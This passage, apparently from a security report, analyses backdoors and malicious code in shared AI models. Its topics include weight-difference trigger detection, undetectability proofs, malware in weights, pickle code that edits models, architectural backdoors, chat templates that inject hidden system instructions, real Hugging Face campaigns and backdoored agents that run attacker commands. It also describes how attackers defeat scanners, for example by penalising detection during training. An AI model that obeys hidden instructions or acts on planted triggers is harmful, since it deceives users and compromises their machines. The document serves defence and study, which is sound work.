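Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, applies this idea to small language models. The method subtracts the weights of the trusted base model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Taken alone, these scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares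 each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean models:

standard score = (score in the suspect − average score in the clean models) / standard deviation in the clean models

In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" had the highest standard score of 49,152 tokens. Across two model families, the highest-scoring token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. A tester can then try that token in the model and look for the rest of the phrase.

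The method needs a base model that the user trusts and several clean models fine-tuned from it. It does not help if the base model has the backdoor. Khilar tested small models and makes no claim about those with much more than a billion weights. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added a penalty for high standard scores to the attacker's training objective, the method failed on every such model. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on clean inputs did not change.

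The US intelligence research agency IARPA had similar difficulties in a much larger programme, TrojAI, which it ran from 2020 to develop ways of finding and removing backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, found that statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models that the tester could compare with others, but was much less effective on large ones. Searching for an input that sets off the backdoor took more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach. The report describes large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

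The programme also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model may learn a false shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit the shortcut much like a backdoor. If a backdoor scanner flags such a shortcut, the weakness is real, but the publisher may have done nothing malicious.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can escape every practical test. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the requested amount.

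Under the paper's definition, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from one trained honestly by the same procedure. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model. The paper's two main results differ in what the tester can see.

Suppose a tester can only give a model inputs and read its answers. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which most cryptography depends), an attacker can add a backdoor to any model that this tester can't detect. The attacker builds in a check for a digital signature and hides a valid signature in the small details of an input. Nobody can forge the signature without the key, so nobody else can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. But this method was not designed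 to hide the check from someone who reads the weights, so the result doesn't settle whether backdoors in downloaded models can be detected.

In the second, the tester has all the weights and the training data. The proof covers a simple type of network with one hidden layer, which computes

decision = sign of Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input. Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ, while the random numbers in each gᵢ stay fixed. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and changes only these random numbers, drawing them from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding the key to x then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the decision. Distinguishing the two distributions is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids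 of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

This rules out a general-purpose scanner that is both efficient and certain to catch every backdoor in every kind of model. It doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that anyone can build an undetectable one into a modern language model and keep it there through training. Training a language model changes all or most of its weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the second kind of backdoor would survive that. Their proof also assumes that the attacker controls the training process. They say that backdoors planted through poisoned data are likely to be detectable, because earlier methods can find statistical traces of them.

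*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the theory to some networks with many layers. In its construction, the weights of honest and backdoored models follow almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester tell them apart. But the first layer must consist of fixed random numbers, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The backdoor also works differently, since its key lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. The paper also points out that, in the 2022 cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well, so the key gives the attacker little extra power.

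Users can also reduce the risk without detecting a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove that it followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers it did not choose. This works when the customer only needs someone else's computers, but is much harder when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise. Users can also add random noise to each input, which can stop a small secret change from triggering the backdoor. However, they have to know roughly how large the attacker's change could be, and too much noise ruins the model's ordinary answers. Further training is less dependable because, as the researchers proved, an attacker can rebuild any network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged.

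### Backdoor scanning on model hubs

As of early December 2026, no model hub appears to run a scanner for learned backdoors on the models that users upload.

In its model catalogue, Microsoft lists "backdoor detection" among the checks it runs on its highest-visibility models before release, but its examples of a backdoor are arbitrary code execution and network calls, which are effects of malicious code. Dang, a vice president at HiddenLayer, says the company's scanner performs these checks before open models enter Azure AI's curated collection. The catalogue also lists a "model integrity" check, which analyses a model's layers and arrays of numbers for tampering or corruption. That could reveal some changes to the weights, but the description mentions no test for triggers. According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender for Cloud, the company's security product for businesses, scans models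 for risks such as embedded malware and unsafe operators.

The computing required is one likely reason why hubs have not gone further. A hub that received 1,000 new language models a day would have to generate 510,000 texts a day for the first step of Microsoft's backdoor scanner alone, and it would need enough memory to run each model. PickleScan takes a fraction of a second per file and does not run the model. Attackers could also download a published backdoor scanner and adjust their models until the models passed. A hub that ran such a scanner would have to tell users which kinds of trigger it covers, or they might take a clean result as proof that the weights are safe.

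## Attacks that are neither simply malicious code nor simply a learned backdoor

Some attacks store a program inside the weights, and others plant a trigger without touching them. Three questions help to sort out these cases:

1. Where in the download is the harmful instruction?
2. What interprets it, and when?
3. Does the harm survive if someone copies only the weight values into a trusted program with a trusted chat template?

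The third question has opposite answers for the two altered spam filters, because a copy of the numbers includes the −6 for "cf" but not the greeting.

### Malware stored in the weights

An attacker can hide malware in the less important digits of a model's weights. For example, they could change the filter's weight of 1.5 to 1.50000721, where the last three digits encode a small part of the program. "Free winner" would then score 2.50000721 instead of 2.5, which doesn't change the verdict. A network with millions of weights can hold the whole program this way.

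Wang, Liu and Cui (2021), in *EvilModel*, measured how much malware a model's weights can hold. They replaced weights in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with pieces of real malware. A 178-megabyte model could hold 36.9 megabytes of it while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy, provided the attacker then retrained the other layers. The researchers uploaded some of these models to VirusTotal, where 58 antivirus engines found nothing suspicious.

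The malware is stored in the weights, but the model never learned it, and the model's arithmetic does not execute it. A separate program on the victim's computer has to collect the pieces, reassemble them and run the result. An exact copy of the weights therefore contains the malware, but the malware does nothing when a trusted program loads them. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the unpacking program in place, so the model delivers more malware to a compromised computer rather than breaking into a clean one.

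Small changes to the weights destroy this kind of payload, because a program with wrong bytes in it usually fails. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning or compressing the model. Gilkarov and Dubin describe an earlier proposal to flip random bits or round the weights in every incoming model, without trying to detect anything first. Rounding would erase the spam filter's hidden digits, but not the −6 of the learned backdoor.

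### Code that alters the weights in memory

Malicious code can also add a backdoor to a model on the user's computer. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* describes a technique from 2024 called Sleepy Pickle, in which a pickle file contains clean weights and code that edits the model as it loads. In one demonstration, the code changed a few weights of GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI language model, so that it gave dangerous medical advice. The code made this change with a version of ROME, the editing method behind PoisonGPT. It checked the computer's time zone first, so an attacker could limit the harm to one region. In another demonstration, the code did not change the weights but replaced the function that runs the model. The new function recorded users' data and revealed it when a trigger word appeared.

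This counts as malicious code under the first two questions, because the instruction is in the opcodes and Python runs it during loading. But later users face an altered model, much as they would with a learned backdoor. Comparing the weights on disk with the publisher's originals would not reveal the change, because it exists only in memory. A scanner that reads the opcodes could detect the extra code, though Trail of Bits considers pickle scanners and restricted loaders too easy to bypass and recommends safetensors.

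The answer to the third question depends on whether someone copies the weights before or after the code in the file runs. Suppose a pickle file holds the honest filter's numbers and some code that changes the weight for "cf" from 0 to −6 in memory. A tool that reads the numbers without running the code gets 0, while one that loads the model normally and then saves it gets −6.

Converting a pickle file to safetensors usually begins by loading it, which can run malicious code that alters the weights. The converter could then save the altered weights in a file that contains no code, leaving a lasting backdoor that no file scanner would detect. Doing the conversion on an isolated machine protects the user's computer but not the converted model.

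Rounding can have a similar effect without malicious code. *Mind the Gap* describes language models trained to behave normally at full precision but harmfully once a user compresses them into GGUF, which rounds the weights to save space. In one test, the rate of insecure code differed by 88.7 percentage points between the two versions. The harm is learned, but a tester who examined only the full-precision weights would miss it, so testers need to examine the version that people will run.

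### Triggers built into the computation

An attacker can keep the honest filter's four numbers and change the rule that uses them:

score = 2 × free + 1.5 × winner + 0 × cf − 1, minus another 6 if the email contains "cf"

This filter gives each email the same score as the filter with the backdoored weight does, but its trigger is in the architecture instead of in a weight.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes such a backdoor, built into image classifiers using only ordinary mathematical operations. An added branch takes the original image straight to a late layer and responds to a small checkerboard pattern. The branch adds almost nothing unless the pattern is present, in which case it adds values large enough to overwhelm the rest of the computation. On a test with ten kinds of image, the model correctly classified 80.2% of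 clean images but 10.0% of images with the pattern, which is no better than guessing.

The researchers then considered a cautious user who keeps the architecture but discards all the weights and trains new ones on a different task, face recognition. This completely removed two backdoors that other methods had placed in the weights, but the architectural backdoor still reduced the model's accuracy to chance. The attacker does lose some control, because it is hard to choose which wrong answer the model will give without knowing the new weights.

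*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys later work with similar results. In one experiment, an architectural backdoor worked 96.2% of the time after the model was retrained from scratch on clean images, compared with less than 2% for a BadNets backdoor. *ShadowLogic* extended the idea to two language models with very little change to their weights.

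In answer to the three questions, the harmful instruction is in the architecture, the machine-learning library carries it out each time the model runs, and copying the weights into a trusted version of the architecture removes it. This remedy is the reverse of the one for a learned backdoor, because the user keeps the weights and replaces everything around them. Users of common models already do this when their library supplies the architecture. The risk is mainly to those who run custom code or use graph formats such as ONNX.

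A tool can inspect such a graph for suspicious branches, but many legitimate networks also have branches that skip layers. In a study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, has flagged several models on Hugging Face for possible architectural backdoors, including one called SoccerTwos. Childress and colleagues call these models suspicious rather than confirmed attacks, because nobody has publicly shown that any of the branches can be triggered.

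### Hidden instructions in a chat template

A chat template assembles the text that a language model reads, so whoever writes the template can add to that text. An attacker can take the publisher's template and insert a condition. If T is the original template, the altered one works like this:

- If the trigger is absent, the model reads T(conversation).
- If the trigger is present, the model reads a hidden instruction followed by T(conversation).

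The chat window shows the user's messages and the model's replies but not the assembled text, so the user never sees the instruction. The template puts it in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions and which models are trained to prioritize. The weights can be exactly those the publisher released, and the model misbehaves because it follows instructions as it was trained to.

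Restrictions on the template engine do not stop this attack, because the engine only checks the condition and adds sentences, which the model then acts on. Fogel and colleagues contrast it with a flaw found in 2024 in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, which let a template run any Python code. A template that exploited the flaw was ordinary malicious code, and the developers could block it by restricting the engine. A template that only adds sentences still works on the repaired version.

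Fogel and colleagues measured the effect on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, using a clean or altered template and a prompt with or without the trigger. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

| Template | Trigger in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 89.6% |
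| Clean | Yes | Close to 89.6% |
| Altered | No | Close to 89.6% |
| Altered | Yes | 14.8% |

In the two middle conditions, accuracy differed from the first by 1.7 percentage points on average. This rules out the trigger phrase alone confusing the models, or the altered template making them worse in general. The wrong answers were also hard to spot. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the right answer was a priest.

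The larger Llama models were more vulnerable. With the trigger present, the model with one billion weights answered 19.2% of the questions correctly, and the one with 70 billion answered 0.2%. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that are better at following instructions are also better at following hidden ones, though they don't claim to have proved this. One exception to the pattern was Qwen3-4B, which kept an accuracy of 67.6%, far higher than some smaller models.

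In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address in the answer. Models did so about 90% of the time when the instruction called for a visible address and 67% when it called for an encoded one. They never did so unless both the backdoor and the trigger were present. The results barely changed across four programs for running models, since all four apply the template before the model receives any input.

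In 3,868 agent test runs on two standard benchmarks, the attack's success rate depended heavily on the model. On the first benchmark, the agent carried out the attacker's task in 68.9% of triggered runs with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen3-8B often ran out of room while reasoning, or its reasoning covered only the user's request, but it was not refusing the hidden instruction.

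Most defences against malicious instructions made little difference, because they check emails, web pages and tool results, while the template adds its instructions elsewhere. One defence reduced Mistral-8B's rate on the second benchmark from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task.

### Checking templates

Hugging Face's scans did not flag the altered models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. The team reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system, and the developers of LM Studio, a program for running models at home, replied that users are responsible for the models they download.

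Templates are still much easier to check than weights, because they are short and readable. A user can extract the template from a downloaded GGUF file and compare it line by line with the publisher's. Checking the template shown on the repository's web page is not enough. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one.

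Fogel and colleagues doubt that this comparison would work at scale, since many organizations change templates for good reasons and each change would trigger a warning. They propose searching for the typical combination of a test on the user's words and an added system instruction, but a skilled attacker could disguise it. A simpler approach would be for a hub to have people review every distinct template once, and then examine only new ones. By the paper's count, Hugging Face had about 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates among them.

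### The November 2026 campaigns

Real attackers have now used altered chat templates. In a scan for the security project Malspark, Düzgün found five malicious models among Hugging Face's 3,273,389 public repositories. All five were GGUF files, and they came from two accounts. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them.

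The account Mir2k uploaded two "uncensored" GGUF models, versions that supposedly refuse fewer requests. Each file had a Windows trojan after the weights. A GGUF file records where its weights begin and end, and the programs usually used to load it ignore anything after them, so the models loaded and answered normally. The safetensors loader would have rejected a file with extra data at the end, because it requires the declared weights to fill the file exactly.

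The templates were clean when Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November. On 26 November the account replaced them with versions containing an instruction to begin every reply with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency. Anyone who downloaded a model before the change had the trojan on disk but not the template that would prompt them to start it. A hub that checks a model only when it first appears would have missed the replacement of the templates.

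The second account, timdedid, targeted agents with three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. When a message contained a very common phrase, the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Düzgün counted 2,428 downloads by 27 November and put "2400+ Victims" in the title, but explains in the article that downloads are not people. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports a later count of 2,807. Neither figure shows how many computers the attackers infected, since loading the models does no harm. The site has also hosted more than these five malicious models. The scan looked for altered templates and hidden bytes, and Ali and Case had found 146 other malicious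 models there by August with a different method.

ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files. File size may be one reason. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, its malware scan covers only files under two gigabytes, and many language models are larger. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick found an identical copy of one timdedid file still available that day on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

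Malspark also released a tool that rebuilds an infected GGUF file with a clean template, no hidden bytes and the same weights. The tool puts the third question into practice, and it works here because neither campaign depended on the weights.

### Backdoored weights that run commands

An attacker can get the same result as timdedid with a clean template. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) trained backdoors into two open models that work as programming agents. A model cannot run a command itself, so it writes a request to use a tool, and a surrounding program called a harness carries out the request, often with all the user's permissions. When the trigger appeared in something the agent read, the backdoored model wrote a harmful request in the correct format, and the harness executed it like any other.

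The attack succeeded in up to 96.2% of trials. Because harnesses increasingly use the same format for tool requests, the researchers could make a backdoor that worked in several of them or in only one. Planting the backdoor at first made the models worse at programming, a sign that might have alerted a careful user to some earlier backdoored agents, but further training recovered most or all of the loss. Someone who read the models' written reasoning could still notice the backdoor, because the models had to mention the trigger there before they acted on it. When Syros and colleagues left these mentions out of the training examples, the attack almost stopped working.

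Such backdoors can also survive further training. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that agents kept their backdoors after fine-tuning on entirely clean data, even as they got better at their ordinary tasks. Zhan and colleagues found that most of their simpler backdoors faded under similar treatment. Malicious examples made up a very high proportion of the original training data in *Malice in Agentland*, a quarter or half, which may explain the difference.

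When a model's weights make an agent run an attacker's command on the victim's computer, the effect looks like malware. The attack is still a learned backdoor, because the instruction is in the weights and survives when someone copies them into a trusted harness with a trusted template. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) points out that such a model can be safe to load and still malicious to run. For agents, the two risks can still be separated by where the instruction is stored, but not by the common test of whether the attack harms the computer or the model's answers.

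### Where two categories are not enough

| Case | Where the instruction is | What interprets it, and when | Does the harm survive copying the weights? | Check that could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware hidden in weights | In the digits of the weights | A separate program, after unpacking | No, though the bytes may | Comparison with the original weights |
| Malware after the weights (Mir2k) | In unused space in the file | Windows, once someone runs the command | No | Comparison of the file's length with its contents |
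| Code that alters weights | In pickle opcodes | Python, during loading | Not if copied from the file, but possibly if copied from memory | Scan of the opcodes |
| Architectural backdoor | In the graph or architecture code | The machine-learning library, at inference | No | Comparison with the publisher's architecture |
| Altered chat template | In the template | The template engine and then the model, at inference | No | Comparison with the publisher's template |
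| Learned backdoor in an agent | In the weights | The model and then the harness, at inference | Yes | Backdoor scan, or a record of the agent's commands |

The third question divides almost all cases into harm that is in the weights and harm that is not, and those two categories are enough for anyone who only needs to decide whether to keep a set of weights. The main complication is code that alters the weights, which starts as malicious code and can end as a backdoor in a saved copy.

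The second of these groups is too broad for someone choosing a scanner. An altered template and an architectural backdoor are both outside the weights, but they change the model's output when a trigger appears, as a learned backdoor does. Neither needs to import a forbidden function or make a suspicious system call, so a pickle scanner has nothing to detect. Microsoft's backdoor scanner would probably miss an altered template too, because it relies on memorized training examples and the template's trigger was never in the training data.

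These attacks need a third category, for instructions that ship beside the weights and change what the model reads or computes. A template is a program, so a harmful one is malicious code in a broad sense, but using "code" that broadly groups together two things that need different checks. A useful way to separate them is by what the instruction itself does. It belongs with malicious code if it acts on the computer directly, as when a template breaks out of its engine to run Python or a graph includes an operation that steals files. It belongs in the third category if it acts only through the model, as when a template adds a sentence to what the model reads or a graph adds a number to a score.

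These categories apply to instructions, and one attack can combine several categories. The Mir2k files contained an ordinary trojan, which could not start by itself, and a template, which could do little damage alone. Removing only the trojan would have left a model whose output directed users to run a strange command, and replacing only the template would have left the trojan on the disk.

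## How security guidance names the two risks

Companies that use other people's models often take their list of risks from published guidance. If that guidance uses one name for both malicious code and learned backdoors, a reader may run a check for one and believe it covers both.

Two altered spam filters can be used to test a document's definitions. One is a pickle file with the original weights and an added call that steals passwords. The other contains no code, but its weight for "cf" is −6. If the document distinguishes the two risks, a reader should be able to give the filters different names using only its definitions.

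### Definitions that separate code from weights

Microsoft distinguishes the two risks most clearly, in its February 2026 announcement about detecting backdoors. It classes code hidden in a model file or its metadata as malware, and describes a poisoned model as one that has "learned a conditional instruction" to do something harmful when a trigger phrase appears in its input. By these definitions, the filter that steals passwords is malware and the filter with the −6 is poisoned.

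Microsoft's definition of poisoning, read literally, is a little too narrow. It covers an attacker who embeds the behaviour during training but not one who edits the finished weights, as Mithril Security did for PoisonGPT. It also specifies a trigger phrase, though the length of the input can also be a trigger. Neither gap would lead anyone to confuse a backdoor with malware.

Microsoft also uses the word "backdoor" for both risks, but distinguishes malicious code in model files as "software backdoors" and tampering with the weights as "language model backdoors". It is less careful in its model catalogue, where "backdoor detection" refers to the effects of malicious code. A customer who had read the February announcement could easily mistake that check for a scan of the weights.

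The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the two risks mainly by leaving malicious code in model files out of its taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that AI is software and has the usual weaknesses of a software supply chain, such as dependence on other people's packages. But the taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine-learning systems, and only some supply-chain attacks do. A pickle file that steals passwords exploits a feature of Python and would work equally well with no weights in it, and the taxonomy's index has no entry for such a file.

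The NIST taxonomy distinguishes attacks by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes some training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker can change the model's parameters or supply a pre-trained model that already has a backdoor. The word "backdoor" describes the result of an attack, which either method can produce.

The attack that produced the −6 could therefore have either name. It was model poisoning if the attacker changed the weight and published the file, and data poisoning if the attacker slipped emails containing "cf" into an honest developer's training data. The file might contain the same four numbers either way. The distinction helps a developer decide whether to guard the training data or the finished weights, but it helps a user less, because the file doesn't show which method the attacker used.

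Vassilev and colleagues also write that scanning model artifacts can help with some supply-chain risks, but that "new approaches are required" to detect the effects of model poisoning. This implies that a file scan is not a test for learned backdoors.

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, publishes *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It sorts attacks by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage. The Execution tactic covers attempts "to run malicious code embedded in AI artifacts or software", which fits the password-stealing filter. *ATLAS* gives poisoning the target model as an example of a different tactic, AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations for an attack on a model. The distinction is less clear under Persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold in a system, because its examples include "manipulated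 AI models", which fits both filters.

MITRE's individual techniques are more precise than its tactics. Under the heading Manipulate AI Model, it has separate entries for poisoning a model, modifying its architecture and embedding malware in it. These entries distinguish the two risks, which the heading alone does not. MITRE also lists architectural backdoors separately, unlike most guidance.

MITRE rates the maturity of each technique, with values including Feasible, Demonstrated and Realized. Taken literally, these mean that a technique could work, that someone has shown it working, and that attackers have used it. Based on known cases, malware in model files would be Realized, since attackers have uploaded it to Hugging Face. Learned backdoors in downloaded models would be Demonstrated, since researchers have built many but nobody has confirmed a real attack. If both risks shared a single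 entry for "malicious models", it would be rated Realized because of pickle files alone, and readers might conclude that attackers were already using learned backdoors.

NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* separates the two risks in the most detail. Agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States issued it together. They give each risk a definition, a question for organizations to ask and, where possible, a code from the NIST taxonomy. Three of their headings are relevant to the two risks discussed here.

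| Heading | Meaning | Key question | NIST codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model serialisation and similar attacks | Someone adds malicious code to the saved package, and the code runs when a user loads it | How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised? | Part of NISTAML.05 |
| Model poisoning | Malicious changes make the model worse, bias it or give it a hidden trigger | How do you ensure your model has not been maliciously modified? | NISTAML.011, .026 and .051 |
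| Model-based malware-embedding (stegomalware) | Someone hides pieces of malware in the weights or metadata | How do you ensure a model is not hiding malware? | Part of NISTAML.05 |

Under these definitions, the password-stealing filter is a serialization attack and the filter with the −6 is backdoor poisoning. The agencies list backdoor poisoning as a form of model poisoning and define it by a hidden trigger in a model that otherwise performs normally. They also count code in an installation script or a preprocessing step as similar to a serialization attack, so the first heading covers custom Python files as well as pickle. The third heading covers malware stored in the digits of the weights, as in *EvilModel*, which would be hard to classify under only two categories.

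The key questions separate the two risks less clearly than the definitions do. "Not compromised" and "not maliciously modified" mean almost the same thing, and a supplier that scans its files for malware could give the same answer to the first two questions. The agencies intend the guidance to inform what organizations ask of their suppliers, so a buyer who copied the questions into a contract without the definitions would lose most of the distinction.

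### Wording that runs the two together

NCSC New Zealand and its partners also blur the distinction when they introduce the risks. They open the chapter on models by explaining that attacks often manipulate a trained model's parameters to cause effects such as "bias, degraded accuracy or embedding of malicious code". This treats malicious code as a result of changing weights, which is accurate for malware hidden in the weights but not for serialization attacks, the first risk they list. An attacker can carry out a serialization attack without changing any parameters.

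Read alone, that sentence suggests that both filters address manipulated parameters. But the definitions follow immediately, and the conclusion lists poisoned data, backdoors and malicious code as separate threats. The document otherwise gets the distinction right, so the sentence seems loosely worded.

The overlap is greater in the 2025 list from OWASP, an open community best known for ranking the most serious security risks in web applications. The list covers ten risks in applications built on large language models, and two entries deal with downloaded models.

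OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines data poisoning as the manipulation of data used to train a model, fine-tune it or produce embeddings (lists of numbers that represent pieces of text). It does not define model poisoning, the other term in its title. OWASP then warns of "risks beyond data poisoning" in shared models, such as malware hidden by "malicious pickling". The next sentences discuss triggered backdoors, which could make a model a "sleeper agent".

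The word "beyond" in this passage separates malicious pickling from data poisoning but not from model poisoning. Because the entry never explains model poisoning, a reader could reasonably conclude that the term in the title refers to a malicious pickle. Both spam filters would then go under LLM04. None of the ten measures OWASP recommends under this entry involves checking a model file for code.

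The examples don't clearly separate the two risks either. OWASP warns that a backdoor trigger could lead to "authentication bypass, data exfiltration or hidden command execution", which sound like the effects of malware. The warning is correct for an agent, since researchers have trained weights that make an agent run harmful commands. But a reader who has just learned about malicious pickling could take this for the same attack. The entry's reading list adds to the confusion by including both *Sleeper Agents*, where a backdoor is a learned behaviour, and JFrog's article about a "Silent Backdoor", where it is a connection to the attacker's computer.

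OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* covers models and other third-party components. OWASP says that some of the entry's risks also appear under LLM04, and that LLM03 covers them from the supply-chain side. LLM03 therefore groups attacks by how they reach the victim, while LLM04 groups them by what the attacker corrupts, so a backdoored model from a hub belongs in both.

Some of the 13 scenarios in the supply-chain entry clearly describe only one of the two risks, while two others mix them. In one of the clear scenarios, an attacker fine-tunes a popular model to score well on safety benchmarks while keeping "very targeted triggers", then publishes it. In another, an attacker injects malware through a service that merges or converts models.

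In the fourth scenario, a company deploys a model from a popular repository without checking it properly, and the model "introduces malicious code, causing biased outputs in certain contexts". Biased outputs in certain contexts fit a learned backdoor, but the stated cause is malicious code, which fits a malicious file. The sentence could be true as written, because the Sleepy Pickle demonstration used code in a pickle file to alter a model's weights during loading. But nothing else in the scenario suggests that OWASP had this unusual attack in mind. A reader who took the sentence literally would expect a scan for malicious code to protect against biased outputs.

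The sixth scenario concerns a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how a larger model behaves. In this scenario, an attacker hides "malicious code" in the adapter, and a developer merges the adapter with the model. The code can then activate while the model runs and let the attacker manipulate its outputs. Apart from the words "malicious code", this describes a learned backdoor well. Merging normally adds the adapter's numbers to the model's own. Any code in the adapter's file would typically run when someone loaded the file, and it would not become part of the merged weights.

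A ninth scenario involves a fake copy of WizardLM, a withdrawn language model, "containing malware and backdoors". This scenario uses separate names for the two risks, but OWASP doesn't define "backdoors" in it. Next to "malware", the word could mean either a learned behaviour or a hidden way into the computer.

Merging the two risks can also make a reader too pessimistic about file scans. OWASP describes models as "binary black boxes" and concludes that static inspection (examining a file without running it) offers little assurance. That warning is fair for the weights of a large model but wrong for the opcodes of a pickle file, which tools such as PickleScan can inspect. A reader who applied it to the whole file might skip a scan that catches many malicious pickles.

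### Codes that lead from one document to another

Security teams often record a risk by its code, and these documents use one another's codes. The agencies' reference for model poisoning works well. The NIST taxonomy has three codes named Model Poisoning because it groups attacks by the kind of harm or the route. NISTAML.011 covers attacks that make a model unusable, NISTAML.026 covers attacks that make it answer wrongly, and NISTAML.051 covers attacks through the supply chain.

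The agencies define serialization attacks clearly, but the reference they give for them is less useful. They map these attacks to "part of NISTAML.05", the code for supply-chain attacks as a group, and the only entry under that group is Model Poisoning. In the section on supply-chain attacks, Vassilev and colleagues mention ordinary software risks in general terms and then discuss data poisoning and model poisoning, but they don't describe an attack through pickle.

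The agencies had little choice, since the taxonomy has no more specific code, and "part of" describes the fit accurately. Still, a company that counted its incidents by group code would count both spam filters under NISTAML.05. If it then looked up that group, it would find only Model Poisoning.

NCSC New Zealand and its partners map their whole guidance, in general terms, to a single ATLAS entry, AI Supply Chain Compromise, so the mapping does not distinguish between the two risks. A malicious pickle file, a poisoned dataset and an insecure hardware driver would all fall under that entry, although ATLAS has more specific entries that could distinguish them.

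The agencies also link to the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for advice specific to language models. Someone who started from their heading on serialization attacks and followed all three references would find the same attack under supply-chain compromise at MITRE, in a group at NIST that contains only model poisoning, and under Data and Model Poisoning at OWASP.

### OWASP's 2026 edition

The new edition of OWASP's list, released in early August (OWASP, 2026), appears to separate the two risks better. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that teaches security testing, places pickle files that execute code when loaded under Supply Chain. It describes Data and Model Poisoning as the corruption of data or model artifacts so that harmful behaviour is "baked in rather than injected at runtime". The password-stealing filter would go under Supply Chain, and the −6 under Data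 and Model Poisoning.

The new boundary still leaves some overlap between the two entries. A pickle file is a "model artifact", so an attacker who adds code to one has in a sense corrupted an artifact. Readers have to infer from the phrase "baked in" that the corruption is in the weights. HackerDNA also reports OWASP's warning that safer formats do not remove the supply-chain risk, because an ONNX graph can contain a backdoor. That is an architectural backdoor, so readers will find backdoors under both entries.

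Invicti, which sells security-testing software, gives a compatible account in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). It describes the supply-chain entry as including "artifact-trust failure" and the poisoning entry as now covering the subversion of fine-tuning. This places tampered files under supply chain and altered learning under poisoning.

But the new edition has created a different source of confusion by renumbering both risks. OWASP moved Excessive Agency from sixth place to third, which pushed Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning down one place each. LLM04, which meant poisoning in the 2025 list, means supply chain in the 2026 list, and poisoning is now LLM05. HackerDNA notes that security testers cite these identifiers in their reports. The full identifier includes the year, but a report that gives only "LLM04" could now be about either a backdoored model or a malicious pickle.

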